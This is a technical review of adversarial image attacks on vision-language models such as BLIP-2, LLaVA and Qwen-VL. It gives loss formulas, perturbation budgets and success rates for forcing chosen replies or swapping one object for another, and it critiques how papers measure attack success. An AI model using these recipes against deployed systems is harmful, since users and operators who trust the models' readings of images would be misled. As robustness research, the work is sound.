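A language model computes next-token probabilities at every position in its input, including the positions of the visual tokens and the question, although nobody reads those predictions. *Enhancing Cross-Prompt Transferability in Vision-Language Models through Contextual Injection of Target Tokens* (Yang, Tang and colleagues, 2024) starts from the observation that, on images attacked in the usual way, these predictions still favour the original content, such as "cat", over the target, such as "dog".

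Their attack therefore adds up three losses:

L = α[β L_visual + (1 − β) L_prompt] + (1 − α) L_output

L_visual moves the prediction at each visual token towards "dog". L_prompt does the same at the positions of the question, but its target is a sentence such as "This image shows a dog". Meaningless characters replace the question's real words. L_output is the usual teacher-forced loss.

The first term, L_visual, can't depend on the question, because BLIP-2 puts the visual tokens before the question and each position can only use the positions before it. Yang and colleagues don't spell out this useful property, which a classifier's loss also has. However, L_visual only measures predictions that no user sees, so a low value doesn't guarantee the right answer.

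Yang and colleagues report an average success rate of 83.5% across 21 target words on BLIP-2, against 67.5% for CroPA. The averages were 59% against 34% on LLaVA and 62% against 41% on InstructBLIP. On BLIP-2, the visual part alone reached 49% and the prompt part alone 45%, so the gain came from combining them. The method did best with names of common objects (92.5%) and worse with words that are hard to picture. For "bad" it reached 37%, against CroPA's 62.5%. The choice of filler character also mattered, with 89% for "!" and 82% for "+".

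Mittal and colleagues got the opposite ranking when they retested both methods on BLIP-2, with 37% for contextual injection and 80% for CroPA. Their different target texts may explain part of the gap, and the success criterion may explain more. Yang and colleagues count an attack as successful if it misleads the model, and one of their examples is the reply "A dog in this image", which an exact-match test for "dog" would reject. Even with the same target text, "unknown", and the same model, BLIP-2, CroPA reached 86% in its own paper and 55.5% in Yang and colleagues' comparison. It's therefore unclear which method is better.

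### Steering attention towards the image

*Attention Hijacking*, from May 2026, targets how the language model combines its inputs. When the model computes a token, each attention head takes a weighted mix of information from earlier tokens. In some heads, the plain attack shifted weight from the question to the image. On new questions, this shift persisted when the attack still worked, but not when the attack failed.

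The new loss makes the shift an explicit aim. For each selected head and each token of the target reply, let a_img be the average weight on a visual token and a_txt the average weight on a token of the question:

L_attention = Σ max(0, r − a_img / a_txt)²

The attack adds this term to the teacher-forced loss. The term is zero once the ratio reaches r, which the main experiments set to 1.5. Because the ratio compares per-token averages, a value of 1.5 with 256 visual tokens and a 20-token question would give the image as a whole about 19 times as much weight as the question.

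The search also includes two rewordings of the original question and reduces the step size over time. The test used 100 photographs and five target replies, again with exact matching and a budget of 16/255. "VMA" is Wang and colleagues' attack with the Adam optimizer. The figures are success rates in percent.

| Model and attack | Same question | Reworded | Unrelated |
|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL-2.5, plain | 92.8 | 34.1 | 3.5 |
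| InternVL-2.5, VMA | 94.4 | 3.5 | 0.1 |
| InternVL-2.5, attention loss | 97.8 | 97.1 | 95.7 |
| Qwen2.5-VL, plain | 26.8 | 12.2 | 1.6 |
| Qwen2.5-VL, VMA | 85.6 | 15.0 | 0.3 |
| Qwen2.5-VL, attention loss | 88.0 | 79.0 | 66.2 |

VMA beats the plain attack on both models when tested on the question used to compute the attack, but it does worse on unrelated questions. Testing on the original question alone is therefore not enough to judge an attack, because a better optimizer can do well there merely by fitting that question more closely.

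In an ablation on InternVL-2.5 with a single target reply, the full attack succeeded on 99.6% of both reworded and unrelated questions. Without the attention loss, success fell to 91% on reworded questions and 14% on unrelated ones. Unlike CroPA, the method didn't gain from many prompts, and success on unrelated questions fell to 92% when the search used six questions. When the perturbation limit was lowered to 4/255, the attack still succeeded on 74% of unrelated questions.

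These results show that the added term works, but the explanation is less certain. One alternative loss pushed the attention weights towards an even spread over the visual tokens, with none on the question. That should also make the image dominant, but the success rate on unrelated questions was only 20%, barely above the 14% without any attention loss. The paper's theoretical argument bounds the effect of a new question by the attention weight on the question's tokens, but it relies on a linear approximation that holds for small changes, and switching to an unrelated question is not a small change.

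The paper doesn't compare the attack with CroPA or contextual injection, and it reports weak transfer to other models.

### Changing the prompt as well

Fang, Fang and Wang (2026), in *Unveiling the Fragility of Vision-Language Models*, also learn a change to the prompt vectors, but theirs supports the change to the image instead of working against it. Both changes lower the loss on the target reply and stay in place during the attack. The change to the image is a single textured pattern used for all photographs, which the method builds by tiling a small patch and adjusting its coarse and fine detail.

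Fang and colleagues report 89% exact matches on OpenFlamingo for the target "I am sorry", against 83% for CroPA. But CroPA changes only the image, while their attack also changes the user's prompt inside the model. Their main measure is how close the output is in meaning to the target, and unaltered photographs already score between 0.34 and 0.47. When they removed the prompt change in a test on LLaVA, the score on general questions was 0.44, slightly below the 0.47 for unaltered photographs, so the altered image alone doesn't seem to have brought the output any closer to the target on those questions.

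There are also reasons to doubt the numbers. The paper gives the image budget as 8/255 in one place and 16/255 in another. In nine of the twelve combinations of model and dataset, the new attack scores exactly 0.050 above the same baseline on all four kinds of prompt. Separate measurements would almost never produce such identical gaps, so the results need independent replication.

### What a reply of "unknown" proves

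When an attack makes a model always reply "unknown", the model must still be using information from the image, because the prompt is unchanged and only the visual tokens can be causing the reply. Luo and colleagues therefore can't be literally right that such a model is "incapable of extracting information from the image". *Attention Hijacking* even makes the model give more weight to the visual tokens. It is still unclear whether the attack stops the model from accessing the photograph's original content or only forces a reply while leaving that content accessible.

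Several results suggest that the attack forces the model to produce a phrase rather than hiding the image's content. If it hid the content, replies that express ignorance should be the easiest to produce. But on OpenFlamingo, CroPA produced "metaphor" 87% of the time and "not sure" only 55%. One of the five target replies in *Attention Hijacking* was "Hello, Good morning.", which is not how a model responds when it can't see a picture. The five targets averaged 95.7% success on unrelated questions for InternVL-2.5, so the greeting must have succeeded at least 78% of the time. Yang and colleagues also show a CroPA image of a horse, with the target "poison", that BLIP-2 described as "the horse is eating the poison", combining the forced word with the original animal. This is a single example, however, and "unknown" may work differently from "poison".

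Follow-up questions could settle whether the image forces the model to answer "unknown" or only prevents it from interpreting the picture. Asking each one in a new conversation keeps the first "unknown" from influencing the next reply. A good first question is one that needs no picture, such as "What is the capital of France?" A model that only has trouble interpreting the picture can still answer "Paris". If it replies "unknown", the image is forcing that answer whatever the user asks.

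That still doesn't show whether the content survives underneath. A researcher could ask "Is the animal a dog or a cat?" and compare the probabilities of the two answers, even if "unknown" beats both. Here are some invented probabilities for the photograph of the dog:

| Image | "unknown" | "dog" | "cat" | Ratio of dog to cat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 0.01 | 0.80 | 0.05 | 16 |
| Blank | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 1 |
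| Attack A | 0.97 | 0.016 | 0.001 | 16 |
| Attack B | 0.97 | 0.004 | 0.004 | 1 |

The user reads "unknown" under both attacks. Under A, the model still favours "dog" over "cat" as strongly as before, and the attack has only raised the score of "unknown". Under B, the model no longer distinguishes the two animals, just as with a blank image. A ratio well below 1 would mean that the attack had replaced the dog with a cat, and further questions about the animal's fur or ears could check whether the model's answers consistently describe a cat. The four-question test of visual-token alignment in the next section takes a similar approach.

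Because a model may favor "dog" whatever the image shows, the test needs many photographs of both animals, with the order of the options swapped half the time. A researcher without access to the probabilities could supply the start of the reply, such as "The animal on the steps is a", and let the model finish it. The attack optimized "unknown" as the first word, so it may have less effect on a sentence that has already begun.

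The difference matters for Luo and colleagues' proposal to protect personal photographs by making models answer "unknown" to questions about an address or a person's gender. If the attack only forces a phrase, those details are still available to anyone who can read the model's probabilities or get it past the first word. The perturbation also rarely transfers between models, so a different model would probably answer the question.

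## What breaks between the image and the answer

An attack that forces the reply "unknown" may leave the photograph's content intact inside the model. An attacker who wants to damage the content itself can use a visual-token loss, which compares the image encoder's vectors for the perturbed picture with another set, such as those for the clean picture. The search for a perturbation doesn't use the language model or its output. If the answers then change, the altered vectors must be the cause. Researchers can trace the damage from those vectors to the point where the model combines the visual tokens with the question, and on to the answer and any written reasoning.

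### Pushing visual tokens away from the clean image

The simplest visual-token loss is

L = −(1/N) Σⱼ cos( f(x + δ)ⱼ, f(x)ⱼ )

where f(x)ⱼ is the encoder's vector for patch j and N is the number of patches. The cosine is 1 when two vectors point the same way, so an attacker who raises L turns each patch's vector away from its clean direction.

*Break the Visual Perception* (Wang, Cao and colleagues, 2024) tests VT-Attack on models that are now several generations old. The attack adds up three losses. The feature loss measures how far each patch vector has moved from its clean value. Patches showing the same object tend to have similar vectors, so the relation loss sorts the clean vectors into clusters and pushes each patch's vector away from the centre of its cluster. The semantics loss makes the summary vector for the whole image less similar to the vector for a caption.

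The researchers judged the outputs of one model, Otter, by hand. The budget was 8/255, and the figures are success rates in percent.

| Attack | Captions | General questions | Requests for detail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random noise | 8.9 | 11.4 | 13.3 |
| Text-level loss | 81.2 | 13.7 | 17.4 |
| Semantics loss only | 86.0 | 31.5 | 65.7 |
| Feature loss only | 88.4 | 69.8 | 78.4 |
| All three losses | 91.4 | 71.5 | 82.8 |

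Random noise succeeds against Otter about a tenth of the time, because any output that doesn't match the facts counts as a success and Otter makes such mistakes even without an attack. Outside captioning, the text-level loss was almost no more effective than random noise. The feature loss accounts for most of VT-Attack's success, and the other two losses add only a few points.

In one example, LLaVA described a clean photograph as "a dog laying on the ground". After the text-level attack, it wrote "a small puppy sitting on a fence", which changes the wording and the setting but still describes a dog. After VT-Attack, it wrote "a person holding a cellphone", which changes the subject as well.

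Wang and colleagues conclude that the attacked images no longer contain visual information that the models can use, partly because different models gave unrelated answers to the same attacked image. The answers could be unrelated because each language model had no usable visual information and relied on patterns learned in training, or because the vectors still carried distorted content that each model interpreted differently. Comparing these answers with the models' answers to a blank image would help to separate the two explanations.

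VEAttack drops the relation and semantics losses and keeps only the cosine loss. As the comparison with classifier losses showed, it does far more damage through the patch vectors than through the summary vector. The measure of distance matters almost as much. On LLaVA-1.5 at 2/255, Mei and colleagues reduced the caption score from 115.5 to 10.8 with the cosine, but only to 46.9 with the Euclidean distance and 70.0 with KL divergence. They suggest that large changes in a few dimensions can increase a Euclidean loss, even though the next layer may largely ignore them. They also state that the cosine did best on every test, but KL divergence reduced VQAv2 accuracy further at 4/255, to 33.2% compared with 38.4% for the cosine.

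They support the approach with a short proof. Suppose a linear layer with weights W carries the patch vectors to the language model. If the attack changes the vectors by at least Δ, the language model's input changes by at least

σ_min(W) · Δ

where σ_min(W) is the smallest factor by which the layer can scale a vector. As long as that factor is above zero, the layer can't cancel the attack. The proof guarantees that some change arrives, but not that it is large enough to alter a word.

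A text-level loss can still do more damage when the attacker knows the task in advance. At 4/255, VEAttack reduced LLaVA-1.5's caption score to 7.1 and its accuracy on TextVQA, a set of questions about writing in photographs, from 37.1% to 10.1%. An ensemble of text-level attacks lowered them further, to 3.1 and 0.0%, but it needed a separate search for each task and about five times as much computing time. VEAttack's images work for both tasks.

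### Giving the visual tokens a destination

The cosine loss rewards any movement away from the clean vectors, so the search may turn a few of them a long way and barely touch the rest. Mei, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *PA-Attack*, add a destination. They average the encoder's vectors over groups of similar photographs to make 20 "prototypes", choose the one least similar to the picture under attack, and maximize

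Σⱼ wⱼ [ cos( f(x + δ)ⱼ, pⱼ ) − cos( f(x + δ)ⱼ, f(x)ⱼ ) ]

where pⱼ is the prototype's vector at position j. The weight wⱼ is larger for patches that receive more attention from the encoder's class token, and the attack recomputes the weights after the first 50 of its 150 steps. (The published version of the weighted formula has an extra minus sign, which would reverse the attack.)

These are the scores for LLaVA-1.5 with 7 billion parameters at 2/255.

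| Test | Clean | VEAttack | PA-Attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| COCO captions (CIDEr) | 115.5 | 10.8 | 6.1 |
| Flickr30k captions (CIDEr) | 77.5 | 10.7 | 4.7 |
| TextVQA (accuracy) | 37.1 | 13.8 | 8.3 |
| VQAv2 (accuracy) | 74.5 | 42.9 | 33.9 |
| POPE (F1) | 84.5 | 47.5 | 29.6 |

VEAttack ran for only 100 steps, but PA-Attack's extra steps explain only part of the gap between them. In an ablation at 4/255, an attack using the plain cosine loss reduced the TextVQA score by 72.8% after 100 steps and 77.9% after 150, while the full PA-Attack reduced it by 86.3%. The choice of prototype made little difference. Across three tests, scores fell by an average of 82.9% with the least similar prototype and 81.6% with the most similar one, compared with 78.1% without a prototype.

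POPE asks whether a named object is in the picture. The VEAttack paper takes a lower score as a sign that the model hallucinates more, meaning that it reports objects that aren't there. PA-Attack's score points to the opposite error. Let r be the share of present objects that the model confirms and f the share of absent objects that it wrongly confirms. If half the questions are about present objects, as in the balanced test,

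F1 = 2r / (1 + r + f)

For an F1 of 0.296, recall can be at most 0.35, even if the model confirms every absent object. The attacked model must therefore have missed at least 65% of the objects in the picture. The F1 score alone doesn't show how many absent objects it confirmed.

### Objects and the relations between them

Banerjee and Saifuddin (2026), in *Adversarial Vulnerability of Relational Reasoning in LVLMs*, used the same cosine loss to test which kinds of question lose the most accuracy under attack. GQA, their main test, separates questions about single objects, such as whether there are cherries in the photograph, from questions about relations, such as whether the biscuit is to the left of a banana. The table gives accuracy in percent at 4/255.

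| Model | Objects, clean | Objects, attacked | Relations, clean | Relations, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 | 85.7 | 70.0 | 57.3 | 35.9 |
| Gemma-4 | 68.1 | 60.0 | 53.3 | 37.7 |

Random noise within the same limit changed none of these scores by more than a quarter of a point, so the direction of the perturbation matters, not just its size. On 637 photographs with equal numbers of object and relation questions, LLaVA-1.5 lost 13.7 points on objects and 19.3 on relations, so the gap doesn't come from relation questions being about more crowded scenes.

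Banerjee and Saifuddin conclude that adversarial perturbations can selectively damage relational understanding. A simpler explanation may be that a question about two objects fails if the model loses either of them. LLaVA-1.5 kept 82% of its clean accuracy on objects and 63% on relations. If it had to recognize two objects independently, it would keep 0.82², or 67%. For Gemma-4, the same calculation gives 78%, and the measured figure is 71%. This estimate is rough, because models can guess some of the answers, but it suggests that a separate weakness in relational reasoning explains little of the loss.

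The pattern isn't universal either. On Spatial-MM, another set of spatial questions, LLaVA-1.5 lost 5.4 points on questions about one object and 1.5 on questions about two. On chest X-rays, Gemma-4 lost 60 points on questions about objects and 52 on questions about relations.

### Where the visual tokens meet the question

The same damaged visual tokens hurt captions more than answers to questions. Mei and colleagues noticed this with VEAttack and examined the language model's attention to explain it. When LLaVA wrote captions, the average attention score from its output tokens was 0.10 for the visual tokens and 0.35 for the instruction. On VQAv2 questions, the scores were 0.08 and 0.47. Mei and colleagues infer that question answering relies more on the question's text and is therefore less affected by a damaged image.

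The paper's TextVQA results don't fit this explanation well. Averaged over three models at 4/255, the attack cut the caption score on COCO by 94.5%, the TextVQA score by 75.7% and the VQAv2 score by 45.2%. TextVQA and VQAv2 both consist of questions, so attention to the question can't by itself explain the gap between them. A more likely reason is that a model can guess many VQAv2 answers without seeing the photograph, but can rarely guess the written text that TextVQA questions are about.

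They also used t-SNE to plot the first visual token's state at each layer of the language model. The layers formed distinct clusters on clean images and scattered on attacked ones. This shows that the disturbance persists through the language model, but a t-SNE plot can't show how large the disturbance is or whether it causes the wrong answer.

In their PA-Attack experiments, Mei and colleagues found that the class token's attention inside the image encoder also shifts during an attack, which they interpret as a move towards backgrounds and distracting objects. LLaVA kept much of its performance with half the visual tokens masked, so they concentrate the attack on the tokens with the most attention. This weighting alone barely helped, with damage going from 93.8% to 93.7% on COCO captions and from 48.4% to 50.9% on VQAv2. Recomputing the weights partway through the attack helped more on TextVQA,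 where damage rose from 81.1% to 86.3%.

Some models combine the image and the question before the language model starts. In InstructBLIP, the Q-Former uses the question to extract 32 vectors from the image. *QAVA* also tests a loss that pushes these vectors away from their clean values. When the test questions were known in advance, this loss did about as well as the text-level loss. Using random questions unrelated to the photograph weakened the text-level loss but barely affected the vector loss. With a single random question, the vector loss reduced the score from 78.0 to 45.7, compared with 44.4 when the test questions were used. Damage to the combined vectors therefore carries over to other questions much better than a change to one answer does. The text-level loss did better on two of the eight models tested, both of them versions of BLIP-2.

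An attack can also target attention directly. The attention-steering loss for unknown questions does this, and so does *MADA-Attack*, which uses perturbations shared by many images.

### Looking inside the language model

Arokiaraj and colleagues used a method called the logit lens to follow their target word, "coconut", through the layers of Qwen2.5-VL. The logit lens applies the model's final scoring step to an intermediate state, which ranks the vocabulary at that point. The table shows how far the attack moved "coconut" in this ranking. A negative number means the word moved towards the top.

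| Result of the attack | Photographs | Shift on entering the language model | Shift at the last layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low loss, coconut in the answer | 38 | −5,724 | −3,754 |
| Low loss, no coconut | 9 | −2,274 | −3,232 |
| High loss | 50 | −3,619 | +1,580 |

They conclude that the encoder corrupts all the images by a similar amount, and that the language model then determines the outcome by amplifying the coconut signal in susceptible images and suppressing it in resistant ones, from about layers 15 to 18 of 28.

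The numbers support only part of this. In the susceptible images, the shift shrank from 5,724 places to 3,754, so the language model did not amplify it. The suppression account should apply best to the nine images where the loss was low but the model didn't write "coconut", yet their shift at the last layer was close to that of the successful attacks. Where the model wrote "coconut", the word still ranked about 15,000th on average at the last layer, so the measurement can't describe the state from which the model chose it.

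The reversal in the resistant images is still a real difference between the groups, but it is only a correlation. To test whether those layers cause it, a researcher would have to replace the layers' states with states from a clean image and see whether the answer changes. Arokiaraj and colleagues could not do this with their software.

### Replacing one object with another

The attacks on visual tokens so far only push the vectors away from their values for the clean image or towards a generic average. Zhang, Narayan and Sarkar instead made each visual token resemble the corresponding token of another photograph, and compared this method with a text-level loss.

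They had Qwen3-VL name the main subject of COCO photographs in one word, then formed 469 pairs of a source photograph and a target photograph. The pairs covered 102 categories and ranged from unrelated subjects to similar ones. They resized each target photograph to the dimensions of its source, so that each visual token had a counterpart at the same position. The alignment loss is

L = −(1/4) Σₛ (1/N) Σᵢ cos( fₛ(x + δ)ᵢ, fₛ(x_target)ᵢ )

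where s runs over the four sets of visual tokens that Qwen3-VL's language model receives and i over the positions. The loss uses no question and no words. The text-level loss, by contrast, had the target's one-word label, such as "cat", as its target text and a single prompt, "What is the main object in this image?"

For each attacked photograph, the researchers asked four questions, each in a new conversation:

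1. What is the main object? The model has to name the target.
2. What does the image show, in one sentence? The target has to be the main object.
3. Is there a [target] in the image? The answer has to be yes.
4. Is there a [source] in the image? The answer has to be no.

An LLM judge, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored the replies. Success required the right answers to questions 1, 3 and 4, and intelligible replies to all four questions. The content of the description in question 2 didn't count, because a model can choose what to treat as the main object.

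At 4/255, alignment succeeded on 38.2% of the pairs and the text-level loss on about 24%. At 16/255, alignment reached 72%, while the text-level loss stayed at about 24%. Alignment had a similar success rate on the older Qwen2.5-VL, 33.0% at 4/255.

As the perturbation budget grew, the model usually began to confirm the target before it stopped confirming the source. At a budget of 2/255, alignment made Qwen3-VL confirm the target on 35.0% of the pairs but succeeded fully on only 8.7%. At 4/255, 42.4% of the aligned images and 44.3% of those from the text-level attack were in an intermediate state, where the model confirmed the target but failed to name it as the main object, still confirmed the source, or both. Larger budgets turned many of these into full successes with alignment, but not with the text-level attack.

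### Why adding a cat leaves the dog

In a classifier, the labels share a fixed total probability, so raising "cat" lowers "dog". A vision-language model answers "Is there a cat?" and "Is there a dog?" separately, and a photograph can contain both animals. The text-level loss rewards only "cat" as the name of the main object, so it can reach its minimum while the model still answers "yes" to the question about the dog.

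Alignment has no term for the source either. But turning the vector for a patch of dog towards the vector for a patch of cat normally turns it away from its old direction. Zhang and colleagues say this is why alignment works against the source as well as towards the target, and the geometry supports their explanation wherever the two photographs have clearly different vectors.

A targeted version of PA-Attack shows the opposite failure. At 16/255, the model denied the source object on 31% of the photographs but named the target object on less than 1%, so removing an object and adding one are separate effects. The result is weaker evidence against PA-Attack's general approach, because this version matches only the encoder's last layer. When Zhang and colleagues restricted their own alignment to the main set of tokens, which comes from that layer, its success rate also fell, from 38.2% to 12.6%.

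Aligning only the three DeepStack sets, which come from earlier encoder layers, had a success rate of 50.1%, higher than aligning all four sets. Du and colleagues found that recolouring an object in those three sets alone changed no answers. The two results are compatible because a pixel attack also disturbs the main set. The DeepStack sets may be better targets for a loss even if the language model relies mainly on the last layer's output.

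The text-level loss may plateau at 24% partly because the researchers stopped the search as soon as every token of the label ranked first, since longer searches made the model's language worse. Each step moved a pixel value by 0.5/255, so eight steps could move it by at most 4/255. If a search stopped within eight steps, attacks with budgets of 4/255, 8/255 and 16/255 would produce the same image.

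The two attacks also differ in more than their loss. Alignment used the Adam optimizer for a full 500 steps, while the text-level attack used simple sign steps and early stopping. Alignment also had hundreds of vectors from a whole photograph to match, while the text-level loss had one word and one prompt. An attacker could add prompts, as in the work on unknown questions, or a second term that rewards "no" when the question is about the dog. The experiment therefore shows that the plain text-level loss leaves the source in place, but a better text-level loss might remove it.

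The scoring adds some uncertainty because Zhang and colleagues didn't check the LLM judge against human ratings. They also labelled each photograph only by its main subject, so some source photographs may already have contained the target. That could be why the model confirmed the target on 8% of the pairs even under PA-Attack at 1/255, which otherwise had almost no effect. The results also cover only two models from one family, because alignment did not converge on LLaVA-1.5 within 500 steps.

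### Blended descriptions

When Qwen3-VL described the attacked photograph of the dog, it placed the tabby cat from the target image on the sunlit stone steps from the source image. Zhang and colleagues call such a mixture "semantic fusion". It can occur even in attacks that pass the strict test, because none of the three required answers concerns the background.

Videos gave more elaborate examples. In one, the source was a scene from a film and the target showed someone peeling a potato. The model described a person peeling a cylindrical object with a knife, but kept the woman, outdoor setting and "SHALIMAR" watermark from the film. When asked for the main object or activity, it answered "banana", which was in neither video. In another example, the model described a video of a cat as a cooking scene in which someone poured a creamy substance into a bowl, but kept the red-capped bottle and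 patterned tiles from the original kitchen.

Zhang and colleagues think that the language model reconciles contradictory visual signals by making up a coherent story. The signals may be less contradictory than that. If the attack aligned the patches that show the dog but not those that show the steps, the visual tokens would depict a cat on steps, and the model would be describing them accurately. Comparing how far the tokens moved in different parts of the picture could distinguish the two explanations. The "banana" fits Zhang and colleagues' explanation better, since neither video contains one. They give examples of fusion but don't report how often it occurs.

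A blended description may be harder to notice than a complete failure, because a user who compares the answer with the photograph will recognize the steps and the light and may trust the rest.

### Why video looks easier to attack

On 128 pairs of short video clips, alignment with a budget of 1/255 succeeded 35.9% of the time and made the model confirm the target in 70.3% of cases. The same budget produced almost no full successes on photographs.

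Part of the difference may come from the data, because the clips and photographs belong to different collections. The attacker also had an advantage that might not exist in practice. The perturbation covered exactly the frames the model would sample, and the researchers stored those frames without compression. A different sampling rate would select unaltered frames.

The number of frames had little effect on alignment, whose success rate at 2/255 stayed between 55% and 63% for sampling rates from 0.5 to 4 frames per second. The text-level loss did worse at higher rates. The share of videos in which the model denied the source fell from 51.6% at the lowest rate to 40.6%, 28.9% and 20.3% with each doubling of the rate. Zhang and colleagues suggest that each extra frame adds evidence of the source that the attack has to override.

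However, the two lowest rates select the same four frames from each clip because of rounding and a minimum frame count, so extra frames can't explain the drop from 51.6% to 40.6%. The drop may come from small differences in how the software labels the clips, or from unstable results. An 11-point difference between identical sets of frames makes the rest of the trend less certain.

### Which words depend on the image

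Damaged visual tokens make a model's output less certain, but uncertainty is a poor measure of the damage, as it was with entropy attacks. Wang, Cao and colleagues measured perplexity, the exponential of the average loss per output token. VT-Attack raised it from 1.7 to 4.5 on LLaVA, so the typical token's probability fell from 0.58 to 0.22. On BLIP-2, the semantics loss alone produced a higher perplexity than the full attack (3.3 against 3.0), although the full attack made the captions slightly less accurate.

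The damage can't affect all words equally, because some depend on the picture and others follow from the text before them. Zhang and Liao (2026), in *Reinforcing Multimodal Reasoning via Token-Level Perception-Grounded Advantage Estimation*, measure this with the KL divergence between the next-token probabilities for the full image, P, and for a version with 60% of its patches masked, P′:

Sₜ = D(Pₜ ‖ P′ₜ)

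Both calculations use the same preceding words. The following example applies the measure to three positions in descriptions of the dog photograph, using invented probabilities.

| Text so far | Full image | Masked image | Entropy, full image | KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "A brown" | dog 0.95, bear 0.03, horse 0.02 | dog 0.40, bear 0.30, horse 0.30 | 0.23 | 0.70 |
| "The dog" | is 0.50, lies 0.30, rests 0.20 | the same | 1.03 | 0 |
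| "It is lying on top" | of 0.99, another word 0.01 | the same | 0.06 | 0 |

Entropy can't identify the words that depend on the image, which is a drawback for attacks that select the most uncertain positions. After "A brown", entropy is low because "dog" is nearly certain, but only because the picture shows one. Entropy is high after "The dog", where the next word is a matter of style that the picture doesn't settle.

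Zhang and Liao applied the measure to 12,800 chains of reasoning that Qwen2.5-VL wrote about 100 questions, using images that had not been attacked. In chains that led to correct answers, entropy fell steadily as dependence on the image rose, so the image narrowed the choice of word. In chains that led to wrong answers, entropy stayed high even at the positions that depended most on the image. The image affected the model's predictions there but left it uncertain which word to choose.

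They also looked for tokens in the failed chains whose entropy and image dependence, taken together, were far from those of the same token in correct chains. These made up 7.64% of the tokens. Three annotators examined 200 of them and classed 68.5% as perception errors, 18.8% as reasoning errors and 3.7% as harmless. A few misread details may therefore be enough to spoil a long answer, although the annotators examined only tokens already selected for their unusual statistics.

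A low value of S doesn't always mean that a word comes from language habits. The remaining 40% of the patches may be enough to recognize a dog. Once the model has written "dog", the text alone makes the word likely to appear again, even though the information first came from the picture. The same mechanism would make an attacked answer fluent. If the damaged tokens turn the first "dog" into "cat", the language model can add whiskers and a tail based on the text. Nobody seems to have tested this by computing S on adversarial images, which would show which words the attack changes directly.

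### Models that reason before they answer

Many recent models write out a chain of reasoning, or rationale, before the final answer. If r is the rationale and a the answer, then

p(a | x, q) = Σᵣ p(r | x, q) × p(a | r, x, q)

The image x appears in both factors, so a perturbation can change the rationale, the answer the model draws from it, or both. If only the rationale changes, the model reasons soundly from a false observation. If only the step from rationale to answer changes, a correct rationale ends in a wrong answer, and a reader could notice the contradiction.

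In an early study, *Stop Reasoning! When Multimodal LLM with Chain-of-Thought Reasoning Meets Adversarial Image*, Wang, Han and colleagues (2024) found that written reasoning made three models more robust to existing attacks, "but not substantially". They then designed an attack that makes the model skip the reasoning and answer directly, and it clearly outperformed the earlier attacks. This suggests that the reasoning had given some protection. It may also reflect an advantage of short targets, since an attack has fewer tokens to get right in a brief answer than in a long rationale.

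More recent experiments separate the rationale from the answer by changing text instead of pixels. *On Robustness and Chain-of-Thought Consistency of RL-Finetuned VLMs* (2026) gave models a misleading start to their reasoning and left the image and question unchanged. Accuracy fell on InternVL3-8B and on a version of it trained for spatial reasoning, as it had on Qwen2.5-VL, and the final answers disagreed with the stated reasoning more often. A corrupted rationale can therefore damage both factors in the formula, even when the image still contains the correct evidence. A pixel attack may do the same, but then the image doesn't contain the correct evidence either.

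The final answer often depends heavily on the rationale. *When Thinking Hurts* (2026) tested Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking on POPE's hardest questions, which the benchmark calls "adversarial" although the images are unaltered. The entropy of the answer token was no better than chance at identifying wrong "yes" answers (0.492, where chance is 0.5), while the entropy of the reasoning did somewhat better (0.647). The answer was already settled before the model wrote it, so an attack that raises only the entropy of the final token would have little gradient to follow on such a model.

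During a long rationale, the model may also rely less and less on the image and more on the text it has already written. Gong, Huang and colleagues (2026) call this "visual forgetting" in *Reflection Anchors for Propagation-Aware Visual Retention in Long-Chain Multimodal Reasoning*. They try to counter it in training by rewarding a larger KL divergence between the model's normal predictions and those it makes when it can't attend to the visual tokens. They apply the reward at uncertain positions, which often contain words such as "examine" and "reconsider". If forgetting is common, an attack would mainly have to corrupt the first description of the image, because later steps would build on it. This is an inference from work on unattacked images.

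The benefit of more reasoning probably depends on what the model can still find out about the image. In an experiment in *Get RICH or Die Scaling* (2025), one model described attacked photographs and Claude 3.7 Sonnet classified them from the descriptions. When LLaVA-1.5, which had no special training against attacks, wrote the descriptions, Claude was no more robust with a budget of 16,000 reasoning tokens than with little reasoning. Claude never saw the photographs, so it couldn't use them to correct a false description. The experiment shows that reasoning can't restore information missing from its input.

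Some systems can, at least in principle, look at the image again. *Assessing Adversarial Robustness of Latent Reasoning Models* (2026) describes a model that reasons in internal vectors instead of words and has operations that act like zooming in and highlighting. In one case, a nearly invisible perturbation led it to a wrong answer, and these operations did not recover the evidence. Zooming in on an attacked image still uses the attacked pixels, so the second look isn't independent of the first.

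*When Thinking Hurts* reports that InternVL3-8B made fewer mistakes on unaltered images when it reasoned. Its rate of false "yes" answers to POPE questions was 6.0% with a rationale and 13.1% without. But the model wrote a rationale for only half of the questions and chose which ones, so it may have reasoned on questions where it would have made fewer mistakes anyway.

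## Judging success when many answers are correct

An attack success rate is the share of attempts that meet a stated criterion. Papers on generated text use very different criteria, so the same altered photograph can count as a complete success in one paper and a failure in another.

Suppose the model captions the clean photograph of the dog "A dog lying on stone steps", and the attacker wants it to write "A cat lying on stone steps". Four attacked versions of the photograph produce these captions:

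- "A puppy resting on steps". This is still correct, so the attack has achieved nothing.
- "A cat beside a dog on steps". The cat has appeared, but the dog is still there.
- "A cat lying on stone steps". This is what the attacker wanted.
- A run of repeated symbols. The caption is useless, and the user will notice at once.

The table shows which captions count as successes under criteria a reader can apply by hand. The target's keywords are "cat", "lying" and "steps", and "resting" counts as a match for "lying". BLEU measures word overlap.

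| Criterion | Puppy | Cat beside dog | Cat | Symbols |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text differs from the clean caption | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Text equals the target caption | no | no | yes | no |
| "Cat" appears | no | yes | yes | no |
| "Dog" is missing | yes | no | yes | yes |
| "Cat" appears and "dog" is missing | no | no | yes | no |
| At least half of the target's keywords match | yes | yes | yes | no |
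| All of the target's keywords match | no | no | yes | no |
| BLEU against the clean caption is below 0.5 | yes | yes | no | yes |
| Text doesn't fit the clean photograph | no | yes | yes | yes |

### Exact match and any change

Exact match compares the output with the target text character by character. It never counts a paraphrase or a stray mention as a success, and it suits a target such as a web address. But it also rejects near matches such as "A tabby cat lying on stone steps", so it understates how often an attack conveys the intended meaning.

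Counting any change in the text errs the other way, because it accepts all four captions, including the correct one about the puppy. The criterion was still in use in November 2026, when Ai, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Attacking Hard-Label Large Vision-Language Models with Model-Sensitive Adversarial Patch Designs*, defined an untargeted attack as successful if the model's text differs from its prediction for the clean image. (Their experiments use a stricter test, based on similarity of meaning.)

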